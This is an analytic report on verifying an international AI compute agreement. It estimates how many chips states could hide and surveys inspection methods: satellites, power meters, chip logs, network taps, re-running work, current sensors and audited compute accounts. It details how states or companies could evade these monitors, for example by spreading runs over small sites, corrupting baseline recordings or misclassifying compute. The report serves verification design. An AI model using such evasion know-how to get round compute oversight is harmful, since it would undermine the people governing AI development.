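The delay could be longer if research stopped being public everywhere. The nearest precedent is fission research after 1940, when physicists stopped publishing and the United States compensated by hiring much of the field. China could bring together many of its own researchers in the same way, but it could not easily recruit those who work abroad.

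Russia would probably lose more, though no one has measured its lag in the same way. It has strong mathematicians but no developer near the frontier, so a covert team would have to learn to run large training jobs with little help from people who had done it, which could plausibly take several years. North Korea's scientists are already cut off from most foreign colleagues, so working in secret would slow them only a little more. But few of them have experience with large models, and stealing or downloading a finished model would be far easier for North Korea than training one.

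Delays of this size help inspectors only moderately. If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding a project in any one year, a two-year delay to a four-year project raises their chance of finding it before it finishes from 59% to 74%. A six-month delay to a two-year project raises that chance from 36% to 43%.

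## How much computing power could a state hide?

The harm a covert project could do depends heavily on how many chips it has. A few hundred hidden chips could be enough to exceed a low cap on training runs, and a few hundred thousand could train a model roughly as capable as the best of 2026. A government could get hidden chips by setting some aside before an agreement began, smuggling them in, or making them in its own factories.

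### What a hidden cluster could train

For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, on 10,000 H100s working at half their top speed, the formula given earlier for training time gives

5 × 10²⁶ / (10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 10⁸ seconds

or a little over 3 years. With 660,000 H100s the same run takes about 18 days.

The chips also need electricity. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates 1.6 kilowatts per chip, the same as at New Carlisle. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Training jobs use about 80% of that in practice, or about 1 kilowatt. Cooling adds between 30% and 110% to that, and Parshall assumes 60%.

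| Hidden H100s | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Power, with cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 years | 1.6 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 3 years | 16 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 4 months | 160 megawatts |
| 660,000 | 18 days | 1.1 gigawatts |

These times leave out the experiments that come before the final run, so a real project would take longer.

The slowest of these runs would not be worth starting, because a later project would overtake them. Parshall uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run that makes sense:

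longest run in years = 1 / (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of chip performance per dollar, the efficiency of training methods, and spending. At today's rates, the answer is about four and a half months. Under an agreement like MIRI's, which would slow all three, it would be about two years. Such an agreement would therefore make slow, small covert runs more worthwhile than they are now. Even so, finishing a run of Grok 4's size in two years would take about 16,000 chips, so 10,000 would not be enough.

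### Chips set aside before an agreement

A state that expected an agreement could keep some of its chips out of the first count, because outsiders don't know where most of the world's AI chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China.

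Most of these chips probably belong to companies that aren't hiding them, but that outside researchers have not identified or had no reason to look for. Inspectors with the manufacturers' sales records could trace many more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave something like a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

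The AI Futures Project's *Covert AI Projects*, a supplement to *AI 2040*, assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States competently carries out Plan A's checks. Under these assumptions, it gives an 80% chance that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation.

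AI 2040 sets the deal in 2029, when the forecasters expect the world to have about 200 million H100-equivalents. At that scale, these percentages amount to between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a median of about 1.5 million. The hidden project in the scenario has about 500,000. If the same percentages applied to the 20 million chips of mid-2026, China could hide between 20,000 and 280,000. An early agreement would therefore leave far fewer chips unmonitored than a late one, even if inspectors missed the same share.

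The estimate rests on judgement, since nobody has tried to count a rival's chips in this way, and the forecasters say members of their own team had different intuitions about it. It also uses a standard of unambiguous evidence, and American officials might suspect a diversion long before they could prove it. The range covers only how many chips China could divert and does not account for the chance that inspectors would find the project later.

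A member of MIRI's team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go uncounted under MIRI's draft agreement. The two groups designed different agreements and their estimates overlap, but both ranges are so wide that the overlap is weak confirmation. A covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could finish a 2025 frontier training run in just over three weeks, while one with 10,000 would take too long to be useful.

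### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The chips that have reached China despite these restrictions are the best evidence of how many can cross a border when a powerful government is trying to stop them.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that diverted compute equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of all the AI compute in China, about 3% of the world's, and about as much as xAI had at the time. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results.

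One estimate, by Epoch AI, adds up the cases of chips diverted from legitimate supply chains that prosecutors and journalists alleged in 2024 and 2025. The total is about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of it. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company, though the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. It is unclear whether the other 50,000 are in China.

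Epoch AI lowered these totals to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised them to allow for undetected smuggling. It guessed that investigators had found about a quarter of the total, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result depends heavily on this guess. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true number is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 400,000 at 25%, and a million at 10%. After these adjustments, the median estimate was 530,000.

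The other estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Reporters had found dozens of dealers. Some described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and one described an order of 2,000. Epoch AI assumed that there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling mostly between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who had arranged their own imports. The median of this estimate was 700,000.

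Epoch AI combined the two estimates by repeatedly drawing random values from each and averaging them, giving more weight to the estimate based on diversion. The combined range is narrower than either original range, but Epoch AI acknowledges that this is partly a result of the averaging. The two estimates also rely on some of the same news reports, so they are not fully independent.

Earlier estimates were lower but compatible. The Center for a New American Security put the number for 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. A ChinaTalk analyst estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk started from the Center's 2024 figure, and Epoch AI used the Center's method for the market inside China, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it appears.

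Smuggling on this scale shows that a determined buyer can get hundreds of thousands of chips past export controls, but not that a state could hide them all from inspectors. The chips went to many separate companies, which use them for their own work. To build a large covert cluster, Beijing would have to buy or seize chips from owners who would notice, or have dealers import new ones for it. However, smuggled chips have no accurate sales record, so auditors who traced chips from the manufacturer forward would lose track of them at the border.

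Smugglers have also faced fairly weak controls so far. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation, but the chips still appear on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. The chip tracking in any of the three proposed agreements would have made most of the smuggling Epoch AI describes much harder, though a government smuggling chips would also have more money and better forgers than the brokers did.

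### Chips made at home

Of the three states, only China could add much to a hidden stock from its own factories, and it cannot yet add a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these gaps mean Huawei produces about 0.5% as much computing power as Nvidia. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to 9 times, which would bring Huawei to about 1%.

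The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also concludes that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. Chinese chips are harder to use as well. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

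Koopmanschap and Barten judge advanced AI chip factories too large and complex to build covertly, so a secret one is very unlikely at present. A government could more easily understate the output of a known factory. If Huawei hid a tenth of its production, the hidden amount would equal about a two-thousandth of Nvidia's production.

Legal imports could matter more than either. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that US exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The more chips a state legally owns before an agreement, the smaller the share it has to divert to equip a covert project.

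### What satellites can see

Large data centres are hard to hide from above because they have to get rid of so much heat. A site with 10,000 H100s produces about 10 megawatts of heat. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, such a site would fit on about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are rare on buildings that size. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. Infrared images can add evidence that the equipment is running.

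Smaller sites are harder to spot. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s with their cooling fit in a shipping container. Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images, and it found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten treat about 10,000 H100s as the smallest site that can be reliably detected when nobody is trying to hide it. They warn that this figure depends on a single test with public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. If a government is actively hiding a site, they think inspectors could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one near the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

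Finding a data centre also doesn't show what it is used for. A 2023 study cited by Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, most of which predate the AI boom. Cryptocurrency mines look much like AI data centres and use similar amounts of power.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows what satellite images can establish about a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. It dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and follows each building through construction. The analysts judged that the first building was working in June 2025 because coloured smears in the image showed that the fans on its cooling towers were turning. They saw water vapour above the towers in March 2026 and cars parked outside another building in May. They left out one part of the campus because it lacks the cooling that AI chips need.

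By August 2026, Epoch AI put the Horinger site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts of power for the machines and a cost of $6.4 billion. The photographs show no chips, so Epoch AI inferred the number from the cooling equipment, Huawei's announcements, the supply and efficiency of Huawei's chips, and a report that about 76% of the racks in the area were in use. If the racks were only half full, the estimate would fall by about a third. Images also cannot show whether the chips are being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Horinger was built openly, and construction began with an official ceremony.

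The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear weapons, ran into the same problem in 2021. Its analysts found a site near Hami in western China in commercial satellite images that seemed likely to hold about 110 missile silos. They could count the construction sites, but they couldn't tell whether China would put a missile in each silo.

Horinger is also a rough measure of how far behind China is in computing power. Epoch AI estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That implies Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents and has evidently overtaken New Carlisle. Horinger could still complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five months. Its chips need about 2.1 kilowatts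 per H100-equivalent before cooling, compared with 1.28 for Nvidia's server, so a covert cluster of Huawei chips would produce roughly two-thirds more heat than an H100 cluster with the same computing power.

### What power records can show

Electricity meters can reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered, draws about 26 kilowatts with cooling, roughly the same as 20 American homes. Parshall argues that nobody could run it on a household meter without the power company noticing. It would also stand out from most businesses that use a similar amount of power, because AI chips run around the clock, while those businesses use much less at night. In one sample of buildings that averaged 50 kilowatts or more, fewer than 1% had such a steady load.

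Power companies already catch smaller users of electricity. Sacramento's utility helped police look for cannabis growers by giving them lists of customers whose average use exceeded 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what 16 H100s need. A utility in Washington State found home cryptocurrency mines by watching for sustained jumps in consumption.

The closest precedent for a search on a national scale comes from British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. That is an average of about 97 megawatts, enough for some 60,000 H100s. Parshall estimates that the growers had some 4,000 sites, each using about as much power as 16 H100s. The utility looked for thefts by comparing the power entering each part of its network with the total on its customers' meters, and eventually cut them by more than 80%. The example is encouraging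 for enforcement, but it also shows how much can stay hidden before anyone looks carefully.

These utilities were investigating private customers and could trust their own equipment. Parshall assumes the same and leaves out sites that generate their own power. Neither assumption is safe when the suspect is the government, which could order a state-owned power company to falsify its records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that some naval reactors already produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a military project might not need the public grid at all. Power records are therefore good evidence against a company or a criminal group, but against a state only if foreign inspectors can install and check their own meters.

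### Trade records and informants

Trade records can show how chips reach a country, but they are a poor guide to how many arrive. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research organisation C4ADS, searched Chinese procurement records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The contracts bundled the chips with other equipment, and the sellers were companies without credentials. The study also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

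At the prices in the Supermicro case, the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would be worth well over $10 billion. The purchases and shipments Kondi identified add up to about a thousandth of that. Kondi counted only chips explicitly named in a document and says the findings almost certainly understate the trade.

Audits can reveal more when someone has information from both the buyer and the seller. Investigators found the gap at Megaspeed by comparing the company's imports with the number of chips Nvidia had counted at Megaspeed's sites. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would regularly make the same comparison, which shows that chips are missing but not where they went.

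Informants can sometimes fill that gap. A covert data centre needs builders, electricians, technicians and guards as well as researchers, and any of them might talk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible within a year, sooner than most new monitoring technology. They are also the only methods here that work about as well on a container of chips as on a large campus. But inspectors can't count on having an informant. Fewer people will come forward in a country whose government can imprison their families than at a company in California, so inspectors can't treat the absence of informants as evidence that a country has nothing to hide.

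### One run on many small sites

A state might spread a training run across many small sites, which are harder to find. Developers normally train a model in one building because the chips must constantly exchange parameter updates. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes, so they communicate much less often and slower connections can be enough. Nobody has published a frontier-sized run of this kind, and estimates of its cost come from simulations based on smaller experiments.

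MIRI acknowledged in April 2026 that this was a loophole in its draft. The draft already banned linking small clusters together for a training run, but an owner caught with one unregistered cluster could deny that it was part of anything larger. MIRI then added a memory limit. Any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s, would have to be registered, even if its chips were slow. Each site has to hold a full copy of the model, so the memory limit also restricts its size. According to MIRI's simulations, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites.

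MIRI also replies that a frontier run would need tens of thousands of sites, and that technicians would have to visit each one. Inspectors who found one site might be able to trace its connections to others. MIRI adds that the initial count of chips would leave few to spread across the sites.

Parshall's figures support MIRI's reply for frontier runs but not for small ones. Suppose that k of the buildings inspectors might search contain part of a covert run, and that the inspectors visit a randomly chosen share s of all of them. The chance that they miss every one is

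(1 − s)ᵏ

Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power for a 16-chip cluster to go unnoticed on the meter. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two years would need about 130 such clusters. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one if they visited 2.3% of the sites over the two years, or about 2,600 a year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 clusters, so inspectors would have to make 24,000 visits a year for the same chance. Under assumptions less favourable to the inspectors, they would need about 6,700 visits a year for the larger run and 40,000 for the smaller one. The American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 a year.

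MIRI's ceiling is lower still, at 10²⁴ FLOP. By the same method, a run of that size would take about 20 chips for two years, which would fit in two small clusters. Random visits would then have to cover 78% of the candidate sites, or more than 90,000 a year. That is unrealistic, so inspectors would have to rely on intercepting the chips on their way to the site, records of who has held each chip, or whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the same point about small sites in general.

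These calculations also assume that an inspector who enters the right building always finds the chips. They use American buildings and meters, and nobody has published a comparable count for China.

### Rented chips

A state can use chips it does not possess. American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in other countries over the internet, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves these chips out. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using compute without something like the identity checks banks run on their customers.

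Rented chips are a problem for export controls but a smaller one for a cap that many countries enforce. The data centre is on someone else's territory, its owner can see how many chips each customer uses, and the host government can order the owner to cut a customer off. A covert project could rent only from a host that didn't check or that agreed to keep the project secret. A large run also keeps thousands of chips busy for months, so the owner would very likely ask what the customer was doing.

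### North Korea, Russia and China

The table compares the three states that critics usually name. The electricity figures are approximate annual averages.

| | North Korea | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | No large stock known | At least several thousand | About 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |
| Domestic AI chips | None | None that compete | About 0.5% of Nvidia's computing power, from Huawei |
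| Average electricity output | 3 gigawatts | 135 gigawatts | More than 1,100 gigawatts |
| Share that 100,000 H100s would use | About 5% | About 0.1% | About 0.01% |
| Researchers | Few with experience of large models | Strong mathematicians, no frontier developer | Dozens of strong developers |
| Outside help | China or Russia, smuggling, rentals under false names | China, smuggling through third countries | Smuggling, foreign cloud companies |
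| Tightest limit | Chips | Chips | Exposure |

North Korea could probably pay for a large cluster. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, enough to buy 50,000 H100s at $30,000 each. Those chips could do a run of Grok 4's size in under eight months. But North Korea would have to smuggle in thousands of servers, and sellers, shippers and foreign intelligence agencies would have many chances to notice. The cluster would also use about 80 megawatts, nearly 3% of the country's electricity, and North Korea has few other large electricity users.

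North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, so sanctions might not stop it from secretly training a large AI model either. However, it had its own uranium for the weapons programme, and it has no domestic supply of AI chips. It could easily smuggle in a few hundred chips, which would be enough to exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. At that scale, a shortage of experienced people would probably limit it more than a shortage of chips.

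North Korea's best chance of a large training run would be for Russia or China to host one. The host would be sharing a powerful technology with an unpredictable neighbour and risking its own standing under the agreement, so such help is unlikely, though not impossible if the host's relations with the West were already very bad.

**Russia** has more electricity than a covert project could need and more people able to use the chips, but it lacks the chips. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had exported 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia in a few months, for about $300 million. Servers of that type hold eight AI chips each, which makes nearly 9,000 chips in all. If all were H100s, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take them about three and a half years. Russia would need at least ten such deals to finish in a few months, and after the first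 few the manufacturers would probably look harder at where their servers were going.

Power use would reveal less in Russia than in North Korea. Parshall cites a May 2026 report by the news agency TASS that Russia's energy ministry put illegal cryptocurrency mining in the North Caucasus alone at 300 megawatts, about as much as 190,000 H100s would use. If Russian officials cannot stop that, foreign inspectors would struggle to detect a smaller load in national electricity figures. They would have to rely mainly on counting the chips that enter the country.

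**China** already has the chips and the researchers, so its main problem would be keeping the project secret. Diverting 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 5% of the computing power it had at the end of 2025, or about 15% of Epoch AI's median estimate of its smuggled chips. The project would draw about 160 megawatts, which is far smaller than the ordinary error in national electricity statistics and so wouldn't show up in them. China also controls its airspace, electricity meters and press, so other countries would have to rely on satellites, intercepted messages, informants and whatever access an agreement gave their inspectors.

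With 100,000 hidden H100s, China could repeat the largest known training run of 2025 in about four months and a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in about eight. The ranges given by the AI Futures Project and MIRI both include a stock of that size, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hiding that many on a single site. China could therefore plausibly hide enough chips to match today's frontier models, given a year's preparation and some luck. A project ten times larger is much less plausible under an agreement reached soon. It would need half the AI compute China had at the end of 2025, and the Chinese companies that lost those chips, their customers and their foreign rivals would notice.

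## Can inspectors tell permitted computing from forbidden training?

A state that had declared two million AI chips would have little need to hide others if it could train forbidden models on the declared ones. Inspectors at a registered data centre can count the chips and see that they are switched on. It is harder to confirm that the chips are being used as declared, for example to answer customers' questions, without learning secrets that the owner won't share with a foreign government.

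### How training and inference overlap

Pretraining and inference put different demands on chips. In inference, the chips run text forwards through the model to produce each new token (a word or part of a word) without changing the parameters. In pretraining, they also work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, so training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, while inference takes about two. Chips in pretraining must also share the changes they calculate, usually every few seconds, which sends huge amounts of data around the building.

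Reinforcement learning blurs this difference because the model's attempts at each task are themselves inference. Writing an attempt takes two FLOP per parameter for each token and learning from it takes six, so writing is only a quarter of the arithmetic. But chips write text inefficiently because they spend most of the time waiting for data from memory. Suppose they reach 5% of their top speed when writing and 40% when updating. The time they need is then proportional to

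writing: 2 / 0.05 = 40

updating: 6 / 0.4 = 15

so writing takes 73% of the chips' time. If the developer throws away the less useful attempts, the share is higher still.

A building full of chips generating such attempts looks much like one full of chips serving customers. They differ in what the developer does with the text afterwards, possibly somewhere else. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a system of accounts for AI companies that classifies these attempts as inference and has a separate entry for customers' conversations that the company later trains on.

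The overlap matters more as developers spend more of their compute on inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the effect on regulation depends on whether that inference happens after training or during it. If developers use it to let finished models think for longer, the models become more capable without a new training run, so a cap on training doesn't limit the gain. If developers use it during training, a rule that counts only pretraining leaves out much of the work. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites, as an example, suggestions that OpenAI trained its o3 model using many runs of the earlier o1.

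### Six layers of verification

The most detailed plan for checking declared chips is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that researchers at RAND and elsewhere published in July 2025. It proposes six layers of verification:

1. Security features built into AI chips
2. Taps on the connections between chips
3. Sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use, together with repeat runs of declared work
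4. Whistleblower programmes
5. Interviews with staff
6. Intelligence gathering by each state

The researchers want each layer to be able to catch a violation on its own. If each of the six layers caught only half of all violations, and they failed independently, about one violation in 64 would go undetected. In practice the layers would not be fully independent, because the same government could tamper with the devices and coach the staff.

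The plan covers work that uses thousands of chips for several months. That includes any attempt to match the frontier, but not a run just above MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which needs only a few hundred chips. Many of the methods below also work much better against large runs than small ones.

### Records kept by the chips

Some AI chips already have security features that could help inspectors. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its software carries an approved digital signature. With confidential computing, the chip encrypts the data it is working on and signs a statement identifying the software it is running. Inspectors could use these features to make each chip keep a log of its activity, including short fingerprints of the model's parameters. A fingerprint changes if the parameters change, but nobody can work out the parameters from it.

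Of the six layers, this one could give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip is doing while keeping the model secret. Its weakness is that both governments have to trust the chip. China might suspect that an American design contained a back door, and the United States might suspect that China had tampered with chips in its possession. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several unsolved problems, such as scanning a finished chip to confirm that its circuits match the published design. Inspectors would also need a way to check the program a chip runs, even if the owner had written it to mislead them. If existing chips turned out too insecure, the parties would have to replace them.

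### Limits and taps on data links

Inspectors could control a chip's connections instead of relying on the chip itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers limiting how much data can enter and leave a group of chips. In its example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection would carry text but not the parameter changes that chips exchange in training.

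Training needs a far faster connection than generating text does. If each of the 128 chips generates 1,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes per token, the group has to send out about half a megabyte a second. The parameter changes for a model with 100 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, come to 200 gigabytes. Sending them once at that speed would take about four and a half days, whereas ordinary training sends them every few seconds.

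Limiting the data sent between groups of chips would expose very few secrets, since inspectors need access to the cables but not to the code. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the limit would probably require only minor changes to existing equipment. But training methods that need less communication between groups would weaken it. A group of 128 H100s could also complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in about six months, so a ceiling as low as MIRI's would require smaller groups. The limit also wouldn't stop chips from generating attempts for reinforcement learning, because the attempts are text, which takes little data to send.

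A network tap is more thorough. It copies the data passing between chips and compares the copy with what the owner has declared. Inspectors could sample connections at random instead of recording everything, and the owner would never know which one they were watching. But the traffic includes the model's parameters and customers' messages, so both governments would have to examine the tap in advance and be satisfied that it reported only whether the work matched the declaration.

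The more ambitious version of this layer puts a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it connects to, and its enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tried to tamper with it. These devices could be fitted to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip. Nobody has yet shown how to verify from a cluster's traffic that it did only the work its owner declared.

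### Repeating a sample of the work

Another way to check a declaration is to do some of the work again:

1. The owner records each job's code, data and results, and gives the inspectors a fingerprint of the record so that it cannot be altered later.
2. The inspectors choose some pieces of work at random.
3. Computers that both sides trust repeat those pieces.
4. The inspectors compare the results with the record.
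5. They add up the chip time that the confirmed work needed and compare it with the time the chips were available.

The random sample can be small. If 1% of the declared pieces are false, inspectors who repeat 300 randomly chosen pieces have a 95% chance of finding at least one false piece.

The comparison is complicated because a chip can produce slightly different results from the same job, as the order in which it adds numbers and the rounding can both vary. Inspectors have to tolerate small differences, which leaves some room for cheating. Commenters on *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* mention statistical tests that may work despite these differences. They also note that DeepSeek has described a way of making inference exactly repeatable with "minimal performance overhead".

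Repeating the work puts the model's secrecy at serious risk, since it requires the model's parameters. The usual proposal is to do it on a small computing cluster that both sides have secured, so that the model can go in but only the verdict can come out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order". Another commenter describes research on splitting a model into a small private part and a large part that is useless without it, so that only the private part would need protection.

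Even a perfect match shows only that the declared work took place. In Step 5, inspectors have to establish that the chips had no time left for anything else, so they need to know how fast the declared work could have run. Suppose a company says that its 10,000 H100s ran at 40% of their top speed, when 50% was possible. It could have finished the declared work in 80% of the time. The remaining 20% is equivalent to 2,000 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists estimating the best possible speed as an open research problem.

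### Sensors outside the chip

Physical sensors could help close that gap, because chips draw power in different patterns for different kinds of work. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), classifying work from power use would probably be difficult if a government was trying to disguise the work, but a recent experiment is more encouraging.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current that a GPU (the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI) drew while idling, training and running inference. The sensor was a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and measures changes in the current without touching the wire inside. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model only to the recordings of idling and inference, the permitted work. The model flags anything that looks different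 as suspicious, so it needs no examples of forbidden training or of the ways an operator might disguise it.

The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised by five evasion strategies. Kimpson also tested it as a continuous monitor on training that an operator had hidden among periods of declared inference. It detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work.

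One alarm is too little evidence to establish a rate, but if it is typical, a data centre that monitored 100,000 chips separately would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them by responding only when thousands of chips raised alarms together for hours, as would happen in a frontier training run, but they would then miss a run on a few hundred chips.

The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. An incomplete recording causes an obvious failure. When Kimpson left out the idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. A corrupted recording is more dangerous because if the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor can later treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording, perhaps by repeating the work on trusted machines.

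Kimpson's method reveals much less about the operator's work than a network tap, since inspectors see only an electrical current. But it counts all inference as permitted, so chips generating attempts for reinforcement learning would probably be mistaken for chips serving customers. The monitor would have to detect the weight updates, which could run on far fewer chips.

### Cryptographic proofs

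A cryptographic proof could let an owner show that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret data used in it, and inspectors would not have to repeat the work. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve. The company first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one set of model parameters. It can then supply a proof with each answer, showing that the answer came from that model. Anyone can check the proof, and the parameters stay secret. Anthropic says such proofs could be one of the tools for checking whether companies follow rules on the pace of AI development.

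Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the proofs add 70 to 95 times as much computing as the inference itself. A company that had to prove every answer would need many times as many chips. If inspectors asked for proofs of a random one answer in a thousand, the extra computing would be 7% to 10%, and the proofs would catch false answers as reliably as repeating the work for a sample of answers.

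FlashProve confirms where an answer came from, but not that the chips did nothing else. *Notes on software-based compute usage verification* asks whether cryptography alone could show that an owner was "not doing very much besides a particular allowed computation". If it could, a pause might be politically easier, because governments could let data centres keep running without installing special equipment. However, its author doubts the question is worth much effort and thinks there is a simpler solution. Proofs of training are also further from being practical than proofs of inference. Earlier systems handled only inference or light further training, for models of up to about 13 billion parameters.

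### Audited records of compute use

All these checks need a declaration to compare the evidence against. Lifland (*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute between research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors verify the figures. The auditors would have to check that the computing they can see matches the published division, and that the company has no computing they cannot see.

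Lifland argues that nearly every limit on AI needs such accounts, even limits that don't mention compute. For example, if a company promises not to use a new model internally for 60 days, auditors must know that none of its chips is running that model. He also wants the accounts to cover research, because methods that companies develop while training is delayed can build up and cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it resumes, and other states may steal them in the meantime.

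Dean and Larsen work out the details:

- The company logs every job with the chip time it used. For a research job, the log also contains the owner, the code, the data and any AI agent that started it. For inference, it contains the model, the customer's account and whether the text later feeds into training.
- AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that could make models more capable and those that could not. The company converts its different chips into a common unit and estimates how many were idle.
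- The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the harmless category.
- An independent auditor checks the result.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a limit reduces the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%, and the share used to serve customers rises to 51%.

The 30 descriptions are a useful check on large errors. If a tenth of the compute in the harmless category were misclassified, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If the share were 1%, the chance would be 26%. But someone would still have to recognise the misclassified project from the company's own description. Many experiments improve both safety and capability, and Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot draw a crisp line between the two.

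Larsen and Dean (2026) think the basic version of their system would be too weak to enforce a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that further safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. The estimate is their own, and nobody has tried the system. In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" and published quickly because they consider the matter urgent.

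Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule being enforced. Larsen and Dean suggest capping the share of compute that goes to capabilities research at 15%, which they expect would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. If the error is 6% of a company's total compute, the company could report 15% and really use 21%, and the cap would still slow its research considerably. But 6% of a million H100s is 60,000 chips, which could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours. The same accounts could therefore be used to enforce a cap that slows research but not, without other evidence, a ban on training above a low threshold.

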